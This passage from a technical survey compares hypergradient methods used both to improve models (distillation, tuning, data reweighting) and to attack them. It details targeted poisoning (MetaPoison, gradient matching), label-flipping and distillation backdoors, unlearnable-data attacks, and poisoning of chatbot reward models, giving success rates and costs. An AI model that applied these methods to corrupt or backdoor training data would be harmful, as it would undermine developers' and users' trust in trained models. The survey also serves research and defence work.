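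The same paper's one-step attack on trained classifiers required only different labels in the outer objective. Wang and colleagues' 2018 paper drew on both hyperparameter tuning and poisoning, citing Biggio and colleagues and Muñoz-González and colleagues as earlier poisoning work. They compared their optimized malicious images with a much simpler attack, a gradient step on real images with false labels. On handwritten digits, some versions of the simple attack changed the classifier's predictions for the chosen category about as often as the optimized images did. On CIFAR-10, the optimized images were far more effective.

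*A Comprehensive Study on Dataset Distillation* (2023) cites this work as evidence that distillation can make poisoning more effective, but only the CIFAR-10 result clearly supports that. It also lists the methods that have replaced Wang and colleagues' distillation method. Most of these match gradients, training trajectories or other features of the data.

### One implicit method for tuning and distillation

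Lorraine and colleagues returned to the implicit formula that Bengio and Larsen had used, but replaced the explicit inverse with a truncated Neumann series. They used the same algorithm for hyperparameter tuning and dataset distillation.

Lorraine and colleagues' distillation experiment had fewer outer variables than their experiment with 50 million penalties. They learned one image for each of 100 categories, again 307,200 pixel values in total, and cited Maclaurin and colleagues and Wang and colleagues as precedents. But the model trained on these images was only a linear classifier. The distilled digits were recognizable, while the colour images were little more than average colours for each category. The paper shows the images but gives no accuracy, so the results demonstrate that the method can handle many outer variables but not how good the distilled data were.

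The evidence for tuning is stronger. They reached a perplexity of 66.4 on a small language model in 18,500 seconds. Bayesian optimization, which chooses the next settings to try by fitting a statistical model to past training runs, took 100,000 seconds and reached a worse perplexity of 69.3. Liao and colleagues have since obtained more accurate inverses with KFAC.

None of these experiments was an attack, although the formula would have applied to one. The next advance in poisoning came from unrolling instead.

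### MetaPoison

*MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) borrows from meta-learning the idea of differentiating through only a few training steps, and it uses the six-layer network from a well-known meta-learning paper. Its targeted attack might, for example, slightly alter some correctly labelled photographs of dogs so that a network trained on them mistakes one particular photograph of a bird for a dog.

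Unlike someone who tunes their own model, an attacker doesn't know the initial parameters or the order of the training batches. Huang and colleagues found that poisons made with one proxy network fitted that network at that moment of its training and failed on new ones. They therefore averaged over 24 networks at different stages:

$$\min_{P \in \Phi}\ \frac{1}{24}\sum_{m=1}^{24} \varphi\big(\theta_m^{+2}(P)\big)$$

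Here $P$ is the set of poisoned images, $\Phi$ limits how much each image may change, and $\theta_m^{+2}(P)$ denotes the parameters of network $m$ after two more training steps on data that includes the poison. The loss $\varphi$ is low when the network gives the bird the attacker's label.

At each outer step, the attacker copies all 24 networks, trains the copies for two steps and differentiates their average loss with respect to the poisoned pixels. The original networks then train without the poison for one more epoch, a full pass through the data. A network that reaches the last epoch starts again from new random parameters. Because the networks are always at different stages, the poisons have to work both early and late in the victim's training.

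Huang and colleagues tested each of these choices. Poisons made with a single network were ineffective, and the success rate rose with the number of networks before levelling off at around 24. Restarting networks from new random parameters, instead of always reusing the same ones, raised the success rate from 51 to 60 per cent. Looking one step ahead was not enough, two to nine steps worked about equally well, and twelve worked slightly better.

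Two steps are enough for poisoning, even though short horizons can badly mislead someone tuning a penalty. In one experiment, the poisons never made the proxy networks misclassify the target within two steps, on average. But a victim trains on the poisons in each of 200 epochs, so their small effects accumulate. The average loss on the proxies stopped improving after about 25 outer steps, while the poisons kept getting more effective against fully trained victims for up to 200. The two-step loss was therefore useful for improving the poisons, even though it was a poor measure of how well they would work.

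MetaPoison was much more effective than earlier attacks against networks trained from scratch. Altering 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images succeeded in 40 to 90 per cent of trials, depending on the network and the categories, and hardly affected overall accuracy. The leading earlier method, which made the poisons resemble the target in the network's internal features, never succeeded in this setting. When the victim instead fine-tuned a network whose parameters the attacker knew, MetaPoison succeeded every time with about 25 altered images.

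Many of the poisons also worked on network designs other than the one used to make them. Huang and colleagues uploaded poisoned data to Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that hides its training procedure. The attack succeeded more than 15 per cent of the time with 0.5 per cent of the images poisoned. Making 500 poisoned images took about six hours on one GPU, though attackers have since turned to methods based on gradient matching, which need less computing.

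MetaPoison did much less damage as an indiscriminate attack, raising the overall error rate by only a few percentage points. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because an indiscriminate attack has to change the model's predictions on a whole set of images instead of one. Their success with targeted attacks therefore did not settle whether deep networks resist indiscriminate poisoning, as Muñoz-González and colleagues had suspected.

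## Cheaper substitutes: matching gradients, trajectories and kernels

MetaPoison unrolls only two training steps, but *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) estimates that one MetaPoison attack on CIFAR-10 still takes as much computation as nearly 9,000 passes through the training data. That paper and others therefore replace the hypergradient with an easier goal, such as altering the data so that a training step on it moves the parameters in a chosen direction. Achieving the easier goal does not guarantee a good value of $\varphi$.

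### Matching gradients

If an attacker could add the target image to the training set with a false label, ordinary training would teach the network the error. But anyone checking the data might notice the label. The attack of Geiping and colleagues instead makes small changes to correctly labelled images, so that their combined gradient resembles the one the mislabelled target would produce. The attacker minimizes

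$$1 - \frac{g_{\text{target}}\cdot g_{\text{poison}}}{\|g_{\text{target}}\|\,\|g_{\text{poison}}\|}$$

Here $g_{\text{target}}$ is the gradient of the loss on the target with the attacker's label, and $g_{\text{poison}}$ is the sum of the gradients on the poisoned images with their correct labels. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between them, so the objective is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. The objective ignores the gradients' lengths because they vary too much during training to match throughout. The attacker adjusts the pixels for 250 steps, using a network trained on clean data with its parameters held fixed. The attacker repeats this from eight random perturbations and keeps the result with the best match.

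To see why alignment helps, let $g$ be the gradient the victim follows at some step, $\gamma$ its angle to $\nabla\varphi$, and $\eta$ the step size. If $\varphi$ is $\beta$-smooth, then

$$\varphi(\theta - \eta g) \le \varphi(\theta) - \eta\,\|g\|\,\|\nabla\varphi\|\cos\gamma + \tfrac{1}{2}\beta\eta^2\|g\|^2$$

For a small enough step, the attacker's loss falls whenever the angle is below 90 degrees. If the alignment objective were not divided by the two lengths, its gradient would be the same, up to a constant factor, as the identity approximation to the implicit hypergradient. The alignment objective therefore leaves out the curvature of the training loss and any effect of the poison on the path that training takes.

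Geiping and colleagues tested ten random combinations of target and category on CIFAR-10, training eight new victim networks on each poisoned dataset. The attacker altered 500 of the 50,000 images by up to 16 of 255 brightness levels. ResNet-18, a standard image network, then assigned the attacker's label to the target in 90 per cent of runs, compared with 42.5 per cent for MetaPoison. On ImageNet, which has over a million photographs, altering 0.05 per cent of them by up to 8 levels succeeded 80 per cent of the time, though in only about ten trials. This took less than four GPU hours, while MetaPoison would have needed more than 500 GPU days. The attacker needs a published pre-trained network and the images to be altered, but not the rest of the training set, which an exact hypergradient would require.

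Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen had used a very similar objective three months earlier to distil data. Neither paper cites the other, but both cite work on reconstructing private training images from their gradients, which may be a common source. In *Dataset Condensation with Gradient Matching* (2020), they start from the goal that a network trained on the synthetic set $S$ should end up with nearly the same parameters as one trained on the original set $D$. Aiming directly at a distant endpoint is difficult, so they ask the two networks to stay close throughout training. If the networks have the same parameters now, they will still have the same parameters after one step of gradient descent as long as their gradients agree. This leads to

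$$\min_S\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta_0}\sum_t d\big(\nabla L_S(\theta_t),\,\nabla L_D(\theta_t)\big)$$

where $d$ is again based on cosines and $\theta_0$ is a random starting point. The algorithm adjusts the synthetic images to match the gradients at the current parameters, trains the network on those images for a few steps, and matches again. It repeats this from 1,000 random starting points.

| | *Witches' Brew* | Dataset condensation |
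|---|---|---|
| Gradient to imitate | That of one target with a false label | That of the real data, one category at a time |
| What the optimizer changes | Small perturbations, usually on less than 1% of the images | Every pixel of the synthetic set |
| Where the gradients match | At one trained network | Along many short training runs |
| Other data in the final training | All the clean images | None |

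With ten synthetic images per category, Zhao and colleagues reached 44.9 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 26.0 per cent for random real images and 84.8 per cent for the full dataset. On the network that Wang and colleagues had used, their method reached 39.1 per cent, compared with 36.8 per cent for Wang's, and the optimization took half the time and half the memory.

### Whether the match lasts

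The ridge example shows how a gradient match can fail later in training. Without the penalty, the two training examples give a gradient of $2\theta - 4$, and a single synthetic example $(1, y)$ gives $\theta - y$. These agree at $\theta = 0$ if $y = 4$. At $\theta = 1$, however, the real gradient is $-2$ and the synthetic one is $-3$, so training on $(1, 4)$ with the penalty ends at $\theta = 1.33$ instead of 1. If the input can change too, the example $(1.41, 2.83)$ matches the real gradient at every $\theta$, and training ends at 1.

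Even this perfect match only reproduces the model that the original data would give, which does worse than the model trained on the distilled example (1, 6) found earlier. Gradient matching can't find that example because its objective contains no validation loss.

A match at all parameters is rarely possible with neural networks. *CAFE* (2022) points out that late in training most real examples no longer produce meaningful gradients, so the synthetic images mostly imitate the few that still do. Because those few differ between network designs, the images are less useful for training an unfamiliar design. Distribution matching compares the real and synthetic images' features instead of their gradients. According to *DAM* (2025), researchers developed it because gradient matching was complex and took too much computation.

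An attacker needs looser alignment than a distiller, because the angle between the training gradient and the gradient of the attacker's loss only has to stay below 90 degrees. Geiping and colleagues prove that if the angle stays below 90 degrees by some fixed margin, and the steps are small enough, the victim's training approaches a point where the gradient of the attacker's loss is zero. Their attack enforces alignment at only one set of parameters, so they also measured it during a victim's training. The average cosine stayed positive throughout. With clean data, it turned negative after the first phase, which means that ordinary training would have tended to increase the attacker's loss from then on.

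The success of the poisons still depends heavily on how the victim trains. Many developers randomly crop and flip images during training. Poisons optimized without these crops and flips succeeded in every run when the victim didn't use them either, but in only 32.5 per cent of runs when it did. Applying random crops and flips while optimizing the poisons raised this to 91 per cent. Network design also matters. In a benchmark that allowed pixel changes of up to 8 levels, poisons made on a ResNet-18 succeeded 45 per cent of the time against the same design and 8 per cent against VGG11, an older one. Making the poisons on six networks of three designs, including VGG11, raised success against VGG11 to 35 per cent.

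He, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack*, tried to make poisons less dependent on one proxy network. They borrowed an idea from sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that looks for parameters whose neighbours also have a low loss, because such models tend to do better on new data. For a poisoner, the loss that should stay low nearby is the attacker's own:

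$$\min_P\ \max_{\|v\|\le\rho}\ \varphi(\theta_P + v)$$

where $\theta_P$ are the parameters after training on poison $P$. The attack approximates the inner maximum with one step of length $\rho$ along $\nabla\varphi$, which makes the poison less effective, and then matches gradients using $\nabla\varphi$ at that point. This adds little computation. With 1 per cent of CIFAR-10 altered by up to 8 levels, success rose from 35.4 to 48.4 per cent. For a backdoor attack that also uses gradient matching, it rose from 31.5 to 49.3 per cent.

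The method searches only within a distance of 0.05 from one trained network. Independently trained networks are much farther apart, so the method cannot find the worst case among all the models a victim might train. But its poisons also worked better against other architectures. Against a vision transformer, which works very differently from a ResNet, the success rate rose from 36.2 to 41.5 per cent with changes of up to 16 levels.

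Geiping and colleagues reported 90 per cent success, but plain gradient matching reached only 72.9 per cent when He and colleagues tested it with the same budget and perturbation limit. He and colleagues attribute the difference to training their victim models for 160 epochs instead of 40.

### Some targets are much harder than others

These success rates are averages over randomly chosen targets. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied gradient matching to 100 CIFAR-10 test images of planes. They tried to make the model classify each image as each of the nine other categories, with eight trials per attack and 1 per cent of the training data poisoned. The average success rate was 78.9 per cent, but 58.7 per cent of the attacks succeeded in every trial and 17.4 per cent succeeded in fewer than 40 per cent of trials.

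Much of the variation depends on how reliably a clean network recognizes the target. Xu and colleagues trained 100 networks without poison and recorded how often they classified each test image correctly across all epochs. Poisoning succeeded 47.3 per cent of the time on the 50 plane images with the highest scores, and 93.8 per cent of the time on the 50 with the lowest. Some successes in the low-scoring group may have needed no poison, because clean networks already gave some of these images the attacker's label.

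The difference was small for dogs at a 1 per cent budget, where attacks nearly always worked, but grew as the budget shrank. At 0.1 per cent, attacks succeeded 26 per cent of the time on the most reliably recognized dogs and 66 per cent of the time on the least reliably recognized.

The score separates extreme targets better than it ranks ordinary ones. In a random sample of 200 plane images, its correlation with poisoning success under gradient matching was only −0.14. It also failed on TinyImageNet, a dataset with 200 categories, where the least reliably recognized images were often harder to poison than the most reliably recognized ones. Xu and colleagues suspect that the scores were noisy because the networks had too few images per category to learn well.

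An attacker who can choose among many targets could use such scores to pick easy ones. The average may greatly overstate the chances of an attacker who has to get one particular image past a classifier.

### Matching trajectories

Gradient matching compares one step at a time, and small mismatches can add up over a training run. Cazenavette, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Dataset Distillation by Matching Training Trajectories*, compare longer stretches. They first train several "expert" networks on the real data and save the parameters $\theta^*$ after every epoch. They then start a "student" network from an expert's parameters at a random epoch $t$, train it for $N$ steps on the synthetic set, and compare it with the same expert $M$ epochs later:

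$$\frac{\|\hat\theta_{t+N}(S) - \theta^*_{t+M}\|^2}{\|\theta^*_t - \theta^*_{t+M}\|^2}$$

The denominator is the distance the expert moved, so parts of the trajectory where it moved little still contribute to the loss. The distiller differentiates this loss with respect to the synthetic images by unrolling the student's $N$ steps, which are a small part of a full training run. It reuses the same experts throughout the optimization.

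In the ridge example, the right synthetic label for the fully trained model is 3. With a step size of 0.1 and a start from zero, matching the real run after one step requires a label of 4, after two steps 3.76, and after ten steps 3.07. Matching after ten steps instead of one therefore removes most of the error, but each extra step adds to the memory that unrolling needs.

On CIFAR-10, ten synthetic images per class gave about 65 per cent accuracy, roughly 20 points more than the original gradient matching. Some of that gain came from better preprocessing and data augmentation. Like gradient matching, the method imitates a model trained on the original data instead of optimizing the validation loss. It may also penalize harmless differences in parameters, because two networks with very different parameters can make the same predictions.

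Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023) turned the method into an attack called FLIP in *Label Poisoning is All You Need*. Their experts train on data with an ordinary backdoor, in which some images contain a trigger and carry the attacker's label. The attacker looks for labels on the clean images that would move a student along the experts' path. These labels can spread across several categories during the optimization. Afterwards, the attacker flips only the labels that shifted most strongly towards a wrong category.

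Flipping 1,000 of CIFAR-10's labels (2 per cent) created a backdoor that worked on 99.4 per cent of images with the trigger and lowered accuracy on normal images by 1.8 points. The trigger never appears in the victim's training images, so inspecting them would not reveal it. The attack suits someone who labels other people's data, such as a dishonest contractor. The attacker still needs the images and enough computing power to train the experts.

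Distilled datasets can carry backdoors too. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023), Liu, Li and colleagues consider an attacker who distils a dataset and gives the result to someone else. The simplest attack, which worked in some cases, adds a trigger to some of the original images before distillation, so that fitting those images carries the backdoor into the distilled data. A stronger attack, DoorPing, keeps adjusting the trigger during distillation and achieved success rates close to 100 per cent. The recipient is unlikely to spot the problem by eye, because distilled images often look strange even when they are harmless.

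### Training as kernel regression

Very wide networks make it possible to replace the inner problem with a formula. As a network gets wider, each parameter moves less during training, and the network behaves more like its linear approximation around the initial parameters. The quantity that governs its training is the neural tangent kernel:

$$k(x, x') = \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x';\theta)$$

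where $f$ is the network's output. The kernel measures how much a training step on $x'$ would change the prediction for $x$. In the limit of infinite width and infinitely small steps, it stays constant during training, as *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?* (2022) explains. For squared error, the average prediction on validation inputs after training for time $t$ is then

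$$\hat f_t = K_{VD}K_{DD}^{-1}\big(I - e^{-\eta K_{DD}t}\big)Y$$

Here $K_{DD}$ contains the kernel values between training examples, $K_{VD}$ contains those between validation and training examples, and $Y$ contains the training labels. The formula has no network parameters, so we can differentiate it with respect to the data without unrolling training.

With unlimited training time and a ridge penalty, the formula becomes $K_{VD}(K_{DD}+\lambda I)^{-1}Y$. The ridge example already has this form, with the kernel $xx'$:

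$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}3 & 1\\ 1 & 3\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}1\\ 3\end{pmatrix} = 1$$

This is the prediction found earlier, and raising the second label by one raises it by 0.25, as before.

Nguyen, Chen and Lee (2020) used this ridge formula for distillation in *Dataset Meta-Learning from Kernel Ridge-Regression* and called the synthetic examples kernel inducing points. The matrix to invert has only one row per synthetic example, so it stays small. In later work with kernels for image networks, Nguyen and colleagues distilled CIFAR-10 into ten images, which gave about 65 per cent accuracy with the kernel formula. A neural network trained on the same images reached only about 50 per cent.

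Yuan and Wu (2021), in *Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, used the formula to make unlearnable data by changing the training images to maximize the predicted validation loss. Here the matrix has a row for every training image, so they split the data into blocks and solved each separately. Large blocks made the attack more effective. In one test, a ResNet-18 reached 89.8 per cent accuracy when they optimized each image alone, but only 39.7 per cent with blocks of 4,000. Images in the same block can jointly mislead the network, so each needs only a small change.

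The attack works without knowledge of the victim's network. With pixel changes of up to 8 levels and a kernel for a different network architecture, it lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.9 to 33.3 per cent. That result depended on choosing a short training time in the formula, and with unlimited time accuracy fell only to 81.5 per cent. Developers normally stop training long before the kernel model would converge, so poison made for the exact minimum takes effect too late, even when the derivatives are exact.

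The infinite-width kernel also leaves out feature learning, because it stays fixed during training. *Evolution of Neural Tangent Kernels under Benign and Adversarial Training*, by Loo, Hasani and colleagues, studies how the kernels of real networks change during training.

The attack did much less damage when Yuan and Wu poisoned only part of the training set, and He and colleagues found the same with newer methods. Their strongest attack of this kind reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.8 to 9.6 per cent when it altered every image, but only to 84.6 per cent when it altered 80 per cent of them. An outsider who controls a small share of a training set would therefore gain little from this approach.

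*A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (Hapuarachchi and Xiong, 2026) compares the attack with other ways of making data unlearnable. The table gives accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. Adversarial training is a defence in which the developer trains on images with small worst-case changes. On unpoisoned data, it gives about 85 per cent accuracy.

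| Altered training data | ResNet-50, ordinary training | VGG-19, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Neural tangent attack | 55.3% | 83.4% |
| Error-minimizing noise | 30.8% | 72.4% |
| Robust error-minimizing noise | 52.9% | 51.1% |
| One-pixel shortcut | 32.2% | 12.2% |
| Error-maximizing noise | 76.6% | 85.1% |

Adversarial training removes nearly all of the neural tangent attack's effect. Two much simpler attacks also do more damage than it does under ordinary training. The one-pixel shortcut changes a single pixel in each image, consistently within each category. Error-minimizing noise makes the training images as easy as possible to fit, so the network learns the noise instead of the pictures. Both the inner and outer steps of its optimization lower the training loss, and neither computes how the data affect the validation loss. A closer approximation to the true hypergradient therefore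 does not necessarily make this kind of attack stronger.

The exact ranking is less certain. He and colleagues found that error-maximizing noise lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy to 12.8 per cent, compared with 76.6 per cent in the table. They trained their network from scratch, while Hapuarachchi and Xiong used a pre-trained one, which had already learned useful features. That may explain much of the difference.

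Neural tangent perturbations are also easy to detect. Hapuarachchi and Xiong fitted a linear classifier to the altered images, and it reached 99.8 per cent training accuracy, compared with 48.0 per cent for clean images. A developer could run the same check before training. In earlier work they cite, estimating and removing the linear pattern raised a ResNet-18's test accuracy from 40.8 to 82.2 per cent.

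## What one solver achieves when used to help and to harm

Few studies use the same solver, meaning the same way of computing and following hypergradients, both to improve models and to damage them. Wang and colleagues did so on a small scale in 2018, distilling images and attacking trained classifiers. Two recent papers cover more tasks. Engstrom and colleagues compute exact hypergradients with REPLAY, and Liao and colleagues approximate them using KFAC.

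### Metagradient descent

Engstrom and colleagues call their method metagradient descent. They first adjust the training routine to make it metasmooth, then repeatedly compute a hypergradient and take a step using only the sign of each of its entries. The table gives their results for data selection and data poisoning.

| Task | Measure | Ordinary training | Best earlier method | Metagradient descent |
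|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting image-text data | Average benchmark score | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Selecting instructions for reasoning | Accuracy on BBH | 35.2% | 35.2% | 36.7% |
| Selecting instructions for general knowledge | Accuracy on MMLU | 41.2% | 41.8% | 42.5% |
| Poisoning 2.5% of CIFAR-10 | Accuracy after the attack | 92.0% | 91.2% | 78.1% |

The image-text result comes from DataComp, a competition in which everyone trains the same model, CLIP, with the same procedure and chooses only the training data. CLIP learns to match images with their captions. The pool holds 12.8 million captioned images from the web, and the score is an average over 38 tests. Engstrom and colleagues start from a random selection. At each outer step they take about an eighth of the pool, add a copy of each example whose extra weight would lower the loss on some target data, and remove a copy of each example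 whose extra weight would raise it. A few such steps beat the previous best score.

Giving the examples extra weight at only one point, step 2,800 of 3,125, saves a good deal of computation because the backward recursion covers only the last 325 steps, about a tenth of the run. The effect at that step serves as an estimate of what another copy of an example would do throughout training. The DataComp score is therefore good evidence that hypergradients can select data, but not that differentiating through the whole run is necessary.

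The target data also helped. For 27 of the 38 tests, Engstrom and colleagues drew target examples from data that accompanies the test, such as ImageNet's training set, and kept the test examples separate. This aimed their selection at the kinds of images in the benchmark. But about a fifth of the pool had disappeared from the web by the time they downloaded it, so they had less to choose from than earlier contestants.

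The gains from selecting instructions are smaller. The task was to choose fine-tuning examples for Gemma-2B from 270,679 candidates. The best earlier method, LESS, picks examples whose gradients resemble those of the target task. BBH, a set of reasoning problems, supplied only 23 target examples, and MMLU, which tests general knowledge, supplied 57. With so many outer variables and so few targets, overfitting is hard to avoid, and the loss did fall further on the target examples than on separate validation examples. The BBH test has 920 questions, so a gain of 1.5 points is about 14 questions and could be luck. The MMLU gain was measured on 18,721 questions, so it is less likely to be luck.

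Engstrom and colleagues used hypergradients to tune a learning-rate schedule. Starting from a constant learning rate, they matched the accuracy of the best of more than 1,000 grid-search schedules after 50 outer steps, but did not exceed it. Those steps need less total computation than the grid search, but they must run one after another, while a grid search can run on many machines at once. Engstrom and colleagues advise against using their method for a handful of settings that people have already tuned well.

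### An attack on the whole test set

In the poisoning experiment, an indiscriminate attack, the attacker replaces 1,000 of 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images and tries to raise the average loss on 10,000 validation images. The attacker can change both pixels and labels. Each pixel must keep a valid brightness and each label must be a valid set of probabilities, which may be split between several categories, but the images need not look natural. At every outer step, Engstrom and colleagues train a new network from random initial parameters on reshuffled data. This cold start avoids the misleading scores that warm starts can produce.

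Poisoning one image in forty raised the deep network's error rate from 8.0 to 21.9 per cent. That is worse than the 16.7 per cent error rate of a much simpler, single-layer network on clean data. Earlier attacks on deep networks had struggled to raise the error rate by more percentage points than the percentage of data they altered, but this one raised it by more than five times that percentage.

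In Gradient Cancelling, the earlier attack in the table, the attacker first picks parameters that perform badly but lie close to those of a clean model, then looks for poison that makes the training gradient zero there. Training would then stay at those parameters if it reached them, but a network that starts elsewhere may never reach them. The paper that introduced Gradient Cancelling reported a drop larger than 0.8 points. Engstrom and colleagues attribute the difference to their requirement that every poisoned image have valid pixel values.

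The attack ran for roughly 800 outer steps, which take about as long as 2,400 to 4,000 training runs. That is feasible for a classifier that trains in a few passes through a small dataset.

Engstrom and colleagues also put the finished poison into the training set of a standard network, whose training is not metasmooth. The standard network's accuracy fell from 92.8 to 82.6 per cent, a drop of 10.2 points, compared with 13.9 for the metasmooth network. The two networks were otherwise closely matched and trained on the same clean images, so this test does not show how well the attack would work if the attacker had to guess the network's design or the rest of the data.

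In 2017, Muñoz-González and colleagues could hardly harm a deep network. The damage from exact hypergradients also suggests that they failed at least partly because their attack was weak.

### KFAC on four kinds of task

Liao and colleagues change only one part of existing bilevel methods, the inverse-Hessian-vector product, so their experiments show fairly directly the effect of using better curvature information.

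The largest benefits for model builders came from weighting examples with noisy labels. BERT-base was fine-tuned on three noisy text datasets, with a learned weight for each example. When only the last layer was trainable, accuracy on TREC, a dataset of questions classified by type, rose from 60.1 per cent without weights to 77.6 per cent with KFAC. Conjugate gradient reached 75.6 per cent, and SAMA, which ignores curvature, reached 62.9 per cent. On the other two datasets, KFAC gained 4.9 and 12.8 points over training without weights, and again did better than both other methods.

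These gains shrank when all twelve layers were trainable. On TREC, KFAC reached 63.7 per cent, compared with 60.6 per cent without weights, and it gained 2.7 and 9.0 points on the other datasets. Liao and colleagues suggest that training fewer parameters makes the hypergradient more stable. Training took about 2,000 seconds with KFAC, ten times as long as without weights but less than half as long as with conjugate gradient. The curvature changes slowly, so recomputing it less often can save more time. In a similar experiment with an image network, recomputing it only every tenth step cut the time per step from 0.69 to 0.26 seconds, but the best test loss rose from 1.24 to 1.35.

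Better curvature estimates mattered less for class imbalance, where some categories have far fewer training examples than others. Liao and colleagues tested two image datasets, each at five levels of imbalance. A small second network weights each example according to its training loss, and the outer objective is the loss on ten images per category. Weights learned with one-step hypergradients raised accuracy by an average of 2.3 points over ordinary training. KFAC added another 0.7 and had the highest accuracy in eight of the ten settings. On CIFAR-100, KFAC beat SAMA by 1.1 points where the imbalance was mildest and trailed it by 0.2 where it was most severe, although Liao and colleagues describe KFAC's advantage there as largest under severe imbalance.

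For poisoning, KFAC replaces the Hessian calculation in an existing bilevel attack. The attacker adds examples equal to 3 per cent of the training set. The table gives the drop in test accuracy in percentage points.

| Victim | Clean accuracy | Flipped labels | BOME | Existing attack | Same attack with KFAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, handwritten digits | 92.3% | 1.5 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 5.4 |
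| Small network, handwritten digits | 98.0% | 0.05 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| Small image network, CIFAR-10 | 64.3% | 0.2 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 3.4 |

With KFAC, the same attack did 1.7 to 2.7 times as much damage and finished sooner, taking 6.2 hours instead of 21.5 on CIFAR-10. Flipping labels by a fixed rule requires no optimization, but it did almost no damage to the two neural networks.

The last task was to make data unlearnable by changing every CIFAR-10 image by up to 25 brightness levels. The table compares the bilevel methods with error minimization, which does not use the loss on clean data.

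| Method | ResNet-18 accuracy after training on altered images | Time to make the alterations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.4% | – |
| Bilevel, conjugate gradient | 78.2% | 11.5 hours |
| Bilevel, BOME | 48.1% | 2.2 hours |
| Bilevel, KFAC | 42.3% | 3.8 hours |
| Error minimization | 32.7% | Under half an hour |

More accurate curvature helped the bilevel methods a great deal, but error minimization still did more harm in less than a seventh of the time. The bilevel objective is also hard to optimize because the loss on clean images has no upper limit and maximizing it can make the gradients explode. The framework that Liao and colleagues use therefore substitutes a bounded loss that rewards wrong labels. Even with this loss, most of the bilevel methods failed when the changes were limited to fewer than 25 levels, while many other attacks of this kind work with 8.

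An attacker who controls only 3 per cent of the data cannot rely on error minimization, because the network still learns the categories from the clean images. A good hypergradient is more useful in that situation.

### Why the two poisoning results are not comparable

On CIFAR-10, Engstrom and colleagues used exact hypergradients to lower accuracy by 13.9 points with a budget of 2.5 per cent, while Liao and colleagues used KFAC to lower it by 3.4 points with a budget of 3 per cent. The two experiments differ in almost every other way too, so we can't conclude that exact hypergradients are four times as effective as KFAC's.

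Engstrom and colleagues attack a modern network with 92.0 per cent accuracy on clean data. Liao and colleagues attack a network with two convolutional layers that reaches 64.3 per cent, so it has less accuracy to lose. They also add poison to the full clean dataset, whereas Engstrom and colleagues replace some of the clean images. Engstrom and colleagues optimize the pixels and labels of 1,000 images directly. Liao and colleagues optimize the parameters of a generator network that produces the poison, and this network may not be able to produce the most damaging images. During the optimization, Engstrom and colleagues retrain the victim from scratch at each outer step, while Liao and colleagues give a continuing model 20 updates.

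Each paper's comparison with an earlier attack is more informative, because it holds most of these things fixed. In both, a better solver made poisoning considerably more damaging. Deciding between exact and KFAC hypergradients would require running both on the same network with the same budget and outer variables.

The two papers also give conflicting evidence on whether complex models are harder to poison. Liao and colleagues read the smaller drops on their neural networks as a sign that they are. But the network that lost 13.9 points is more complex than any of theirs, so the smaller drops may instead be due to their attack having poorer hypergradients for deeper networks.

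### Learned weights for reward models

Weights that let a builder ignore poor data should also help against deliberately planted bad data. Driss and colleagues tested this in October 2026 on reward models, which score a chatbot's answers and learn from people's choices between pairs of answers. All seven researchers are affiliated with one of two companies, Hiddenweights or Arena. Arena collects such choices from the public and released the data used in the tests. Andrew Ilyas, one of the seven, also helped develop REPLAY. Replication by researchers without a stake in the method would be valuable.

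They trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters on 155,577 choices by Arena users and measured its loss on pairs of answers to questions in science, mathematics and programming. Without weights on the training examples, the loss was 0.663, barely better than the 0.693 of a model that gives every answer the same score. Learning weights over repeated training runs reduced it to 0.557. In a separate comparison with methods that keep only the most useful examples, learned weights gave a loss of 0.578, and the best of those methods gave 0.619.

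Learning the weights requires a trusted target set, in this case 6,796 pairs with labels from qualified annotators or automatic checks. A builder who has such pairs could also train on them directly. Driss and colleagues compared the options and got the best result at every budget by using 250 pairs to learn the weights and training on the rest. So the method may not need much trusted data, although its advantage over ordinary training was largest when such data were scarce.

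The experiment closest to a defence against poisoning mixed the human choices with up to 10,000 that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or adversarial users. Training on the mixture without weights could harm the model, especially when bots supplied a large share of the data. Learned weights restored performance in almost all cases, and the weights of the bot examples fell during the optimization. Real abuse makes this test more realistic than one with random label errors, but the people behind the bots did not know about the weights, so they had not optimized their answers against them.

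Driss and colleagues also prove a result for linear regression in which some training labels are false. Suppose the builder keeps a share $\alpha$ of $n$ training examples, with $\alpha$ below one half, and picks the subset that gives the lowest loss on the target set. As the errors in the false labels grow without limit, the probability of keeping even one such example is at most

$$\exp\!\big(-n(\tfrac12-\alpha)^2\big)$$

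With 1,000 examples and $\alpha = 0.4$, this is about 1 in 22,000. The proof assumes that about half the labels are correct and that the builder can find the best subset, which gradient descent on weights does not guarantee. It also concerns extreme errors, which a careful attacker would avoid by choosing examples that look useful for the target task.

Driss and colleagues also reused the weights from the 0.5-billion-parameter model to train models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. At every size, the weights gave better results than ordinary training, and no more hypergradients were needed. The researchers also replaced the separate weight for each example with a learned rule, which has 4,609 parameters and computes a weight from a numerical summary of the text. The rule can therefore weight examples that arrive later. These results don't show whether poison carries over to larger models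 equally well, since its maker does not control how those models are trained.

The outer objective need not resemble the training loss. In another experiment, Driss and colleagues wanted the reward model to rank whole chatbots in the same order as human voters. Training directly for this gave a rank correlation of 0.325, worse than the 0.541 from ordinary training. Keeping the ordinary loss but learning weights to improve the ranking raised the correlation to 0.625. This method is useful to a builder whose real goal makes a poor training signal, and would be equally useful to an attacker, whose goal is never the victim's training loss.

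### Choosing text for language models

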